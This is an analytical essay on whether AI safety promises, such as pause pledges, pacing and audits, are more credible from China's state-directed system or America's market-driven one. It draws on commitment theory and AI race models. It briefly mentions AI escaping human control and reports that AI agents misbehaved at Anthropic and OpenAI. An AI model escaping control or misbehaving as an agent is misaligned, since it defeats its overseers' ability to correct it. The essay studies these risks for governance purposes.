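# Are AI safety commitments more credible from state-directed or market-driven systems?

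## What makes a promise to limit AI credible

Governments and AI companies both publicly promise to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence. These dangers include AI systems escaping human control and criminals using AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. A company may promise to test a new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to delay training until it has better safeguards. A government may promise to make developers register their models, or to keep humans in charge of military decisions. Keeping such a promise takes money and time that a rival who has promised nothing does not have to spend, so a company or government may break its promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

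In September 2026 the two countries that build the most advanced AI seemed to take opposite sides on slowing its development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, called for a slowdown on 12 September, and leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX endorsed the idea the same day, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Two days later a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry dismissed such calls as "fear-mongering", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). None of these people had yet promised to slow down by any particular amount. If they did, would the promise be more credible from private companies competing in a market or from a government that can give its companies orders?

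Much American thinking about AI already assumes an answer to this question. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) describes an argument he often hears, that the United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it cannot slow down unless China does, and China will not, so the United States cannot. Even if China agreed to slow down, each government would have to believe the other's promise, and Washington's promise would cover companies it does not own.

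### Commitments, pledges and restraint

A safety commitment is a public promise by a company or government to do, or refrain from, something to reduce the risks of AI. The term covers more than slowing down. In September, for example, Anthropic promised to let in embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with ongoing, employee-like access inside an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that they would check that a company follows its own safety practices and report incidents, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

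A pause pledge is a promise to stop or delay training or releasing models under stated conditions, and its worth depends largely on those conditions. In the November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that people could build AI safely. This pledge is very loose because its trigger is a belief inside the company, which outsiders cannot verify. A pledge to stop whenever an independent tester finds that a model can help make a biological weapon would be much easier to enforce.

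Pacing means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the advance of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. A promise to pace is harder to define than a promise to pause, because a slowdown has to be measured against some baseline speed. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) discusses measuring speed by what models can do, by how much computing power goes into developing them, or by how a company divides its resources between running present models and building new ones. As of mid-September, the industry had not agreed on any of these measures. Until it does, outsiders cannot disprove a company's claim that it is pacing itself.

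The September calls contained less unilateral restraint, meaning restraint that does not depend on rivals doing the same, than the headlines suggested. Amodei proposed evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic took on the evaluators on its own, but inspection does not by itself slow a company down. The limits on speed depended on rivals joining in and, because competition law restricts agreements between companies, on help from the government. David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they refused, people would know they had only wanted regulation that favoured them, or an election stunt.

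A commitment is credible when observers have reason to expect the promiser to keep it even if breaking it would benefit the promiser. Credibility is different from sincerity. A cynical executive can make a credible promise if he would lose his job for breaking it, while an honest executive's promise may not be credible because investors may replace her or a competitor may overtake her firm. Economists and political scientists have formal accounts of why promises like hers fail.

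### Will, power, visibility and price

Whether a promise to limit AI will hold depends on whether the promiser wants to keep it and can do so, whether outsiders can check that it is being kept, and what the promiser would lose by breaking it.

Will is the hardest of these to judge from outside, and critics of the AI companies do not always base their arguments on doubting it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) was willing to assume that Amodei's worry is genuine, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race, preparing to sell shares to the public and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion. Those facts give even a sincere person strong reasons to reconsider later.

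Companies and governments can usefully promise only limits they have the power to enforce. A company controls only its own training runs, and Leicht warned that if even one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains. A president can make a promise on behalf of a country but may still need the legislature to write the limit into law, and the next president may reverse it.

Verification, meaning outside checks that a promise is being kept, is still immature for AI. Singer described the science as nascent and said it was not yet clear what is technically possible. Penalties also depend on verification, because a breach has to be detected before anyone can punish it. The penalty may be a fine, a lawsuit, lost customers, lost votes, or the departure of staff who joined a company because of its promise.

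A promise can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of major AI companies signed an accord on "Super Intelligence", the name Trump now prefers for AI. The signatories promised internal monitoring, outside audits and board oversight for their frontier models, the most capable models at a given time, but the accord created no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. The signatories have ample power to keep the promise because they run the laboratories, and real audits would let some outsiders see whether they do. But they would face almost no penalty for breaking it. Trump described the agreement as "morally binding", according to Webindia123's *Trump signs "morally binding" agreement on Super Intelligence with tech czars* (2026). Basu (2026),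 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The signatures are weak evidence of the companies' will to keep the promise, since signing required so little of them.

### State-directed and market-driven systems

In a state-directed system, the government sets the goals of AI development and can order companies to change course. In a market-driven system, competing private companies decide what to build, within the law. China and the United States both fall somewhere between these two extremes.

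Ownership of AI developers differs less between China and the United States than one might expect, and in both countries the owners stand to gain from developing AI quickly. Most of China's leading developers are private firms that compete for customers much as American firms do. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. On the American side, Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company, and xAI is now part of SpaceX. OpenAI put off selling shares in 2026, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, gave safety work as the reason.

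The larger difference is who can stop a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. In the United States, that is ordinarily the company's own executives and board. Leicht said in September that Trump had shown no interest in supporting a slowdown and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. House Speaker Mike Johnson went further and said that AI companies could regulate themselves, according to *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters for the remark.

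In China, both company managers and officials can stop a training run. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, described a system of mandatory model registration and testing, with technical standards written jointly by experts from industry, universities and government. Regulators built it to control what AI systems put online, and have since used it to require labels on AI-generated content, set strict rules for companion chatbots and introduce early safeguards on AI agents. These rules mainly govern services offered to the public, so a halt to training would more likely come as a direct instruction from officials, which a Chinese company has little room to refuse.

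The American government does intervene, however. It restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and earlier in 2026 it had a public dispute with Anthropic over the company's work with the Pentagon. Singer noted that Anthropic's models also help the government adopt advanced AI. A government that depends on these companies has some leverage over them, but also a reason to want them to hurry. Castillo and Chan (2026) reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* that Trump responded to the calls for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins AI, wins". An American company can therefore promise a slowdown that its own president opposes, so it matters whether an "American" promise comes from a company or the government.

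The right to sue matters because courts can penalize broken promises. In the United States, investors, customers, state attorneys general and federal agencies can sue a company over its public statements, usually on the narrow ground that the statements misled people. Companies can also sue to block government orders, so the courts that might hold a company to its promise might also strike down a limit on AI. Chinese law lets people sue companies, and even government agencies over particular decisions, but the courts work under the leadership of the Communist Party. A lawsuit to hold the central government to its own AI policy would be unlikely to succeed.

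Beijing can impose or withdraw a limit on AI with few legal obstacles. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) trace a cycle since 2017 in which the Chinese leadership has moved between control and growth according to how it judged China's technological standing and its economy. A Chinese promise to restrain AI may therefore not last when the leadership's priorities next change, just as an American company may abandon its promise when a faster competitor appears.

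### Five questions

Comparing a Chinese regulation with an American chief executive's essay requires asking the same questions about both: what the government or company promised, what it would gain by breaking the promise, who could check, what happened, and how we know.

Vague promises often lack credibility from the start. On 20 November 2026, a day after meeting the Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed to do some "joint guardrails" for AI. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) noted in *Trump on superintelligence* that China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little. No one has said what the guardrails are, so if either country later did something reckless, nobody could say whether it had broken the agreement.

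The gain from breaking a promise changes over time. Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead China's, since beyond that point the Chinese projects would pull ahead. By his reasoning, an American promise to go slowly is easy to keep while the lead is wide and becomes harder to keep as it narrows. Keeping the promise for a year with a comfortable lead would be weak evidence that it would be kept in a close race.

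How well outsiders can check a promise to limit AI depends on what they can see and who can send them away. Embedded evaluators might read a company's logs and internal messages, which is far more than most outsiders see, but Anthropic admits them voluntarily and could stop. Governments give each other much less access. Sheehan wrote that if Chinese officials say they are testing for some danger, American officials cannot just take their word for it. He thought talks were still worth having because they often show whether the other side has thought seriously about a risk. This is evidence that officials understand a danger, but not that they will act on it.

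A company may keep or break its promise to limit AI, but it may also rewrite the promise shortly before it falls due. If the condition that would trigger a pause never arises, the company has neither kept nor broken its pledge, however good its conduct looks.

Outside observers have much more evidence about AI companies in the United States than in China. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement calling for tools to slow the field, and Amodei acknowledged that AI agents had misbehaved at Anthropic as well as at OpenAI. Independent information about Chinese laboratories is scarcer, and foreign analysts rely heavily on official texts and private conversations, which can support different readings. Leicht and Singer, writing the day after the foreign ministry's reply, said that Beijing had rejected the idea of slowing down. Two months later, Sheehan and Zhuang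 (2026) looked beyond the official statements in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* and found scepticism rather than rejection. They reported that the official anger was mostly about how Amodei had written about China, and that some influential Chinese policy experts were interested in pacing. If companies in both countries broke their promises equally often, observers would still probably learn of more breaches in the United States.

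A short list of broken promises may also mean that few promises were made. Suppose a company keeps seven of its ten safety commitments, while a government makes none. The company has broken three more promises than the government, but the government has no rate of keeping promises to compare with the company's 70 per cent. Another party that promises only what it already planned to do will keep every promise without showing how it behaves under pressure.

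At the Trump–Xi summit in Washington in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down, as Lee (2026) pointed out in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. If both countries raced ahead the next day, neither government would have broken a promise to slow down, so an observer could not learn from their clean records whether either would keep one.

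## Commitment theory applied to governments and to companies

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has yet had to keep a promise to slow AI down when doing so would hurt its own interests, so anyone judging such a promise has to reason from incentives. Economists and political scientists developed theories for doing this long before modern AI, mostly by studying inflation, government debt and threats of war.

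### Why honest promises fail

A government can break a promise that it fully meant to keep. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) models a government that shares the public's goals and understands how the economy works. Such a government does worse by choosing the best policy afresh at each moment than by following a well-chosen rule, because people act on what they expect it to do, and once they have acted, its best choice changes.

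"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a river plain that floods. The government would rather nobody lived there, so it announces that it will not build dams and levees. If people believed the announcement, they would stay away. But they can see that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the cost, so they build the houses and the government builds the levees, even though its aims have not changed. A law against building on the plain would have worked, because it would not have depended on what officials wanted to do later.

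The simplest version of the model has two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and a function S(x₁, x₂, π₁, π₂) measures how well society does. The public's decision x₁ depends partly on the policy it expects in period two, so a government planning both policies in advance takes into account how π₂ affects x₁. When period two arrives, x₁ has already happened. A government free to choose again ignores that effect and picks a different π₂, unless expectations have no influence on x₁ or a change in x₁ would make no difference to S.

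Kydland and Prescott's main application was inflation. In their model, unemployment falls below its normal level only when prices rise faster than people expected. If everyone expects stable prices, the government gains by letting them rise a little. The public works this out and expects inflation, so prices rise and unemployment stays at its normal level. If the government could bind itself to keeping prices stable, unemployment would be the same without the inflation.

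Economists call a promise time-inconsistent if it is sincere when made but no longer in the promiser's interest when it falls due. A pause pledge is vulnerable to this problem because most of its benefits arrive early. Lawmakers who believe the pledge may decide not to regulate the company, and cautious researchers may choose to work there. By the time a model triggers the pause, the company already has these benefits and faces only the cost of stopping. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made a similar prediction about American laboratories' voluntary agreements to share information with the federal government, judging that they would probably prove insufficient as the cost of transparency rose (CNAS 2025).

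Governments that regulate AI can face a problem like the one in the flood plain example. Suppose a government announces that it will shut down any model its developer cannot reliably control. Once hospitals and banks depend on such a model, the government may prefer paying for extra safeguards to switching it off. Companies that foresee this will build the model anyway.

### Tying hands, sinking costs and giving hostages

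A commitment device makes a promise more credible by ensuring that whoever made it would lose something by breaking it, or could not break it at all. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can strengthen their position by giving up options. One of his examples is a company's legal capacity to be sued. Companies don't want to be sued, but one that couldn't be would struggle to borrow money, because lenders could not enforce its promise to repay.

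Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds of costly signal that national leaders can send. A leader who ties her hands arranges to face a penalty later only if she breaks her word, for example by making a vow in front of voters. A leader who sinks costs bears them immediately, whatever she does afterwards, for example by spending money to mobilize troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, pointed out that mobilizing troops both sinks costs and ties hands, since it costs money and also raises the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible in a model that allows for this.

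CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied the distinction to AI. It classes a public commitment to test models as tying hands, and licensing and registration requirements as sinking costs, because their expense is built in from the start.

Sunk costs are weak evidence that a promise of restraint will be kept. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might reassure rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Spending money up front shows good faith only if a peaceful country is more willing to spend it than an aggressive one. Here the aggressive country has more to gain from keeping its rivals calm, so it will pay too. The same reasoning applies to companies. A laboratory that has spent heavily on a safety team has shown that it can afford one, but the spending does not make skipping a test next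 year any less profitable.

Tying hands is more promising because it changes what the promiser gains later. For political leaders, the usual mechanism is audience costs, the loss of support or office at home for publicly backing down. The theory began with threats. If a president publicly threatens another country and voters would turn on her for backing down, the other government has a reason to believe her. This requires that the audience can punish her and thinks worse of a broken threat than of no threat, and that the other government knows she is at risk.

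Promises of restraint fit the theory less well than threats do. Patell and Guest doubted that American voters would want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Voters may be more willing to punish a leader for breaking a promise to limit AI if they think the promise protects them too. A president who publicly promised parents that no company would release a model able to design a virus would probably have more to lose by breaking her word than one who promised China a slower training schedule.

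A third device is the hostage, something valuable that the promiser hands over and loses if it breaks its word. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) used the idea to explain how firms support trade with each other when both have made specialized investments that they cannot undo. A hostage reduces the profit from cheating and can compensate the victim. Offering one may also be evidence that the promiser intends to keep its word, since a firm that plans to cheat will be reluctant to put up a large one.

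A country could back its promises about AI by using computer chips as hostages. Patell and Guest suggested that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely as long as it kept its promise. If it broke the promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest acknowledged that the US government is very unlikely to accept this today. A country that had gained an enormous advantage from AI might also see the loss of computing power as trivial, even if that loss would be painful now, and it might be able to take the chips back by force.

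The most extreme commitment device makes a breach impossible. For example, a developer might build models that lack some dangerous ability and could never acquire it. Patell and Guest found this hard to do and harder to prove, because foreign observers would have to inspect the known models and also make sure that no secret ones existed.

Many promises are also meant to outlast the person who made them. Patell and Guest describe a "type shift" problem, in which officials are replaced and power may change those who stay. *The AI Risk Spectrum (2025)* gives the American example of a 2023 executive order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. The requirement disappeared after the presidency changed hands.

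### Can a government that makes the rules bind itself?

A government that can order every laboratory to stop training can just as easily order them to start again, which weakens what appears to be the strongest possible commitment device. North and Weingast (1989) made the classic version of this objection in *Constitutions and Commitment*, arguing that a rule has a very different effect when the ruler can readily revise it. They studied seventeenth-century England and judged credibility by whether people would lend the king money.

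The early Stuart kings were poor credit risks. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10 per cent. When the loan came due, he paid the interest but required the lenders to renew the loan. The Crown then paid no interest for several years, cut the rate to 8 per cent on its own authority in 1624 and did not repay the principal until 1628. James also sold the title of baronet for £1,095, promising to create only a fixed number. He soon sold more than that, and by 1622 the price had fallen to £220. The courts gave little protection, because the king paid the judges and dismissed some who ruled against him.

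North and Weingast described two ways a ruler can make his promises credible. He can build a reputation for keeping them, or he can accept rules that prevent him from breaking them. They found that reputation alone rarely lasted. A king who expects to borrow again has a reason to repay, but a king who may lose his throne in a war cares much less about future loans, and European rulers were often at war. Similarly, if leaders came to believe that national survival depended on having the best AI models, they might sacrifice their reputation for keeping promises.

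After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 replaced James II, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of a loan and could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament represented wealthy people, including many who might lend to the government, so it had reason to block a default. From 1694 the new Bank of England handled the government's loan accounts, and the government could not easily use a new loan if it had failed to honour earlier ones. These limits on its power let the Crown borrow the money to fight a major war against France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in the early 1690s to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

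Historians dispute how much of this the revolution caused. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), by the political scientist Gary Cox, records critics' objections that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that interest rates did not fall sharply afterwards. North and Weingast's own figures partly support the critics, since the government was still paying 14 per cent on some loans in 1694. Cox still credits constitutional reform, but points to different reforms than North and Weingast do. The dispute weakens the claim that there was a sudden break more than it weakens the claim that checks on a ruler make his promises more believable.

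By this argument, a Chinese AI safety promise is less credible if it depends only on the leadership's continued approval. An American promise is also less credible if it rests on an executive order, which is easier to undo than a statute.

Political scientists have offered two replies on behalf of states without competitive elections. The first is that leaders in such states can face audience costs because other members of the elite can remove them. Removing a leader takes coordination, since each official would join a plot that was going to succeed but nobody wants to be the only plotter. Coordination is easier where the leader does not personally control the secret police and appointments. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the KGB's support, and nearly all of them kept their jobs. In North Korea, by contrast, Kim Il Sung once purged seventeen of the twenty-six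 members of his Politburo, so foreign governments had no reason to think that a colleague could punish him.

On this account, the important distinction is whether leaders answer to anybody, and some one-party states belong with the democracies because their leaders do. China's parliament abolished the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018, and Xi Jinping took a third term as party leader in 2022. If officials are now less able to remove him, audience costs are a weaker guarantee of his promises than they would have been for his recent predecessors. Even officials with the power to punish him for breaking a promise on AI would have to want to, and those who believe that China is behind might be angrier if he kept it.

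The second reply concerns ruling parties. In *Investment without democracy*, Gehlbach and Keefer (2011) asked why people invest in autocracies, where the ruler could take their money. In the model from an earlier draft (Gehlbach and Keefer, 2007), the ruler names some investors as party members. After people invest, he decides whose profits to seize. His victims can resist, but resisting is safe only if enough of them do it. Party members find out when he robs other members, but nobody can see what happens to outsiders. He can therefore take from only a few members without setting off a revolt, and members invest because they know this.

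Their main case is China. Mao Zedong kept party officials from organizing and used the Red Guards to attack his opponents among them. Deng Xiaoping introduced rules for promotion and evaluation, which let officials see how the leadership treated their colleagues. Local officials then reinvested the profits of township businesses, although no law guaranteed that higher authorities would leave those profits alone. Average incomes grew by less than 2.5 per cent a year between 1952 and 1980, and growth roughly tripled afterwards. In later research, summarized by the University of Chicago, Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu add that autocracies lose these advantages when one person dominates, as policy becomes unpredictable and investment dries up.

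Under this model, a well-organized party could credibly promise the heads of Chinese laboratories that it will not ruin them if they obey an order to slow down, which would make a Chinese slowdown easier to carry out. But Washington and the general public are outsiders in the model, and nothing in it makes promises to them more believable.

### What can hold a company to its word

A company that limits itself can lose customers, researchers and investment to its competitors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that companies therefore cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement. Rivals may still sometimes hold back together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would both lose everything in a disaster and finds conditions under which neither races, though restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities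 until they release them.

A company operates under laws it cannot rewrite, a constraint that North and Weingast found missing under the Stuarts, so it can use contracts as commitment devices. For example, an AI company might borrow money for a data centre under a loan agreement that allows the lenders to demand repayment if the company releases a model without an outside test. A court would enforce that clause if the lenders asked.

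However, the lenders might not enforce the clause. If the untested model looked very profitable, the company could offer them a higher interest rate to waive it, and both would benefit. A contract protects the public only when the other party would lose from a breach and cannot easily be paid to excuse it. An insurer that would have to pay for an accident would therefore enforce a safety promise more reliably than an investor who would share the profits.

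Shareholders can push a company to hurry, but they can also sue it over misleading statements. American courts often dismiss these lawsuits when the statement was a vague expression of good intentions, so a precise promise exposes a company to more risk and is more credible. Some AI developers, including Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, though, only shareholders can sue the directors for failing to do so.

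Staff may have more power than either group, because skilled researchers are scarce and can leave for a competitor. Like officials in a one-party state, they face a coordination problem, because a company can easily dismiss one critic but cannot replace hundreds of researchers at once. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed Sam Altman, and he was back within days. This showed that staff can overrule a board, but they acted to restore a chief executive, not to enforce a safety promise. Many also owned shares in the company, so their financial interests could lead them to side with investors.

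Journalists mainly affect the chance that a broken commitment is detected. They can report it to the customers, courts and legislators who are able to punish the company. Reporters and whistleblowers can do this more easily in the United States than in China, where the state controls the press.

### A worked example with invented numbers

The arguments fit into a simple rule. A promise holds when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it:

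p × F ≥ G

Here p is the chance that somebody detects the breach, F is the penalty if they do, and G is the gain from breaking the promise. The numbers below are invented, and the units could be billions of dollars or anything else that both a company and a government value.

Suppose a company has promised to hold back a powerful model. Breaking the promise would gain it 100, with 70 from winning or keeping business that would otherwise go to domestic rivals and 30 from business that would otherwise go to foreign ones. If caught, it would lose 80 through lawsuits, lost customers and departing staff. Even if it is certain to be caught, the company expects to gain more than it loses, so it breaks the promise.

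If a government makes the promise for all its laboratories, they no longer have to fear each other, so the 70 disappears and only the 30 from foreign competition remains. With the same penalty of 80, the promise holds once the chance of detection reaches 30 ÷ 80, or 37.5 per cent. But if nobody can punish the government much and the penalty is only 20, the promise fails even when detection is certain.

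| Who makes the promise | Gain from breaking it | Penalty if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company acting alone | 100 | 80 | None is enough |
| Company whose domestic rivals face the same legal limit | 30 | 80 | 37.5 per cent |
| State binding all its laboratories, strong penalty | 30 | 80 | 37.5 per cent |
| State binding all its laboratories, weak penalty | 30 | 20 | None is enough |

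A market-driven system has to reduce the company's gain from breaking its commitment. A law that imposed the same limit on every domestic developer would cut that gain from 100 to 30, and the existing penalty would then be large enough. Without such a law, the penalty would have to rise to at least 100 if detection were certain, or 125 if the chance of detection were 80 per cent.

A state-directed system already has the smaller gain from breaking its commitment, provided that the government applies the limit to every laboratory, but it still has to raise the penalty. In the example, the penalty must rise from 20 to at least 30, or 60 if foreign observers have only an even chance of catching a breach. The increase could come from party elites willing to remove a leader, assets held abroad, or trading partners ready to retaliate. Inspectors would improve the chance of detection, but with a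 penalty of 20 they could not make the promise credible by themselves.

The gain of 30 from breaking the promise is probably the most doubtful figure in the example. A government may value military and diplomatic advantages that do not appear in any company's accounts, and it may value them most in a crisis. If a confrontation over Taiwan raised that gain to 90, a penalty of 80 would no longer be enough, even with perfect monitoring.

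## Mathematical models of AI races

How much a company or government gains by breaking a promise to go slowly depends on what its rivals do. The worked example above assumed a figure for this gain, but economists can calculate it with race models. The players in these models are companies or governments that each choose how fast to develop AI or how much care to take. Finishing first wins a prize, such as most of the market, while a disaster harms everyone. The modeller then looks for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player would gain by changing its own choice alone. If slow development is an equilibrium, players have a reason to keep a promise to go slowly even without outside enforcement. Otherwise, at least one player has a reason to break it.

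### Taking risks to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races starts from. Several teams compete to create the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

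A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. The cost is that the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n among n teams, and would now be running an extra risk of ε. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the equilibrium:

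s = μ / (e × n)

If μ is at least the enmity, e, times the number of teams, n, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise, adding teams or increasing enmity makes disaster more likely. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving e lowers the chance to zero with two teams and 60 per cent with five.

This race also becomes more dangerous as the teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. For two bitter rivals with μ equal to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if nobody knows anyone's capability, 33 per cent if each team knows only its own, and 42 per cent if each also knows its rival's. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close will cut precautions to stay ahead.

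That result relies on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between states in which luck also affects the outcome. States that learn they are far apart compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. Unless small leads are nearly decisive, the race is safer when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. This matters for inspections, because an inspector who checks a promise may also reveal how close the rivals are.

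### The danger that each lab leaves out

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much faster competing AI companies go than they would under a common rule. The race begins with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use to make models more capable. Danger comes from using capable models and from training stronger ones whose properties nobody knows yet. Safety research reduces both dangers, so going slowly gives the research time to work, but it also means spending longer with dangerous models.

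In this model, a catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. If one of three equal labs speeds up, it keeps the whole benefit of finishing sooner but considers only its own loss from the added danger, which is a third of the industry's loss, or 1/N if there are N labs. No lab in the model considers the harm to the public.

Gan compares labs by asking how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a lab would accept it. Under a common rule that binds every lab, the required reduction is r, the monthly discount rate, which measures impatience. A lab choosing for itself requires much more:

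N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

The formula multiplies r by N because the lab counts only one Nth of the danger. The rest of the formula comes from competition for the prize, which is commercial leadership. Here κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to earn. A lab that speeds up alone takes some of its rivals' chances of winning. When all labs speed up together, no lab's chances change, so a common rule removes this incentive.

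With three labs, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, a racing lab accepts a month's delay only if the delay cuts the danger by at least 8.3 per cent, which is 33 times the reduction the common rule requires. The contest between the labs accounts for 7.5 of those 8.3 percentage points.

These figures describe a scenario, and Gan took several of them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, three companies racing at full speed finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then set κ to produce that behaviour. The contest's large share of the total therefore follows mostly from the starting assumptions. Still, the exercise shows that if the danger is that high, impatience and shared risk alone cannot explain why labs would race so fast.

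| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| Three labs, with speed not affecting who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, with a delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

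The benefit of a common rule shrinks if AI is less dangerous. When Gan lowered the chance of catastrophe at full speed to 25 per cent, the rule reduced the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

One lab's restraint achieves far less than the common rule. If one of the three slows to the rule's pace, the other two reduce their research only from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. A voluntary pledge by all three to go that slowly would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again. Raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent would make the labs race harder and lower the risk only to 54 per cent. Gan concludes that September's White House accord, which requires audits but sets no speed limit, would not slow the race.

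Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, agree that more competitors mean more danger. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Beyond a critical number of firms, each keeps racing even though it expects success to do it more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt it anyway. They are more hopeful than Gan about a single company's promise. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that rivals should slow down too if one firm can credibly commit to caution, though that firm still needs some way to convince them.

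Surprisingly, Gan finds that open release could slow the race as much as a common rule. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making models more capable, no lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. A lab that sped up would also speed up the whole industry, bringing its own benefits and the shared danger closer in the same proportion. This works only if labs publish everything immediately, because a delay gives the publisher a head start and private research restores the incentive to race. Foreign rivals can also read the findings. Gan considers only the danger of AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend, which leaves out criminals who might use what the labs publish.

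### Pacing without an enforcer

Labs in Gan's model choose a pace and keep it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

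Firms can either race at full speed forever or pace themselves. Under pacing, two firms that are level with each other and with safety knowledge advance at the same rate as safety knowledge. If both have gone slightly too far, they pause until safety knowledge catches up. If one firm is ahead of the other, the follower races to draw level, and the leader decides when to pause and let it. The leader may pause at once or race on for a while first, which keeps its lead the same size but takes it further ahead of safety knowledge. It never pauses if safety knowledge is too far behind, because it would lose too much growth during the wait while its existing models remained dangerous. Firms that could have sustained a pause early may therefore be unable to sustain one later.

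A leader that pauses gives up its lead because it expects both firms to go slowly once they are level. If the American government expected China to keep racing once the two were level, this reason for pausing would disappear.

Whether pacing can last depends on how the danger of racing, which Fudenberg and Koh express as a single rate λ, compares with two thresholds:

(1 − g) × (α − β) and (1 − g) × α

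The lower threshold is the extra profit growth the firms get when both race instead of pacing. If λ is below it, both firms do better by racing, and no agreement to pace forever can last. The upper threshold is the extra growth one firm gets by racing when its rival races regardless. If λ is above it, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader does better by holding back for a while, even against a rival that always races.

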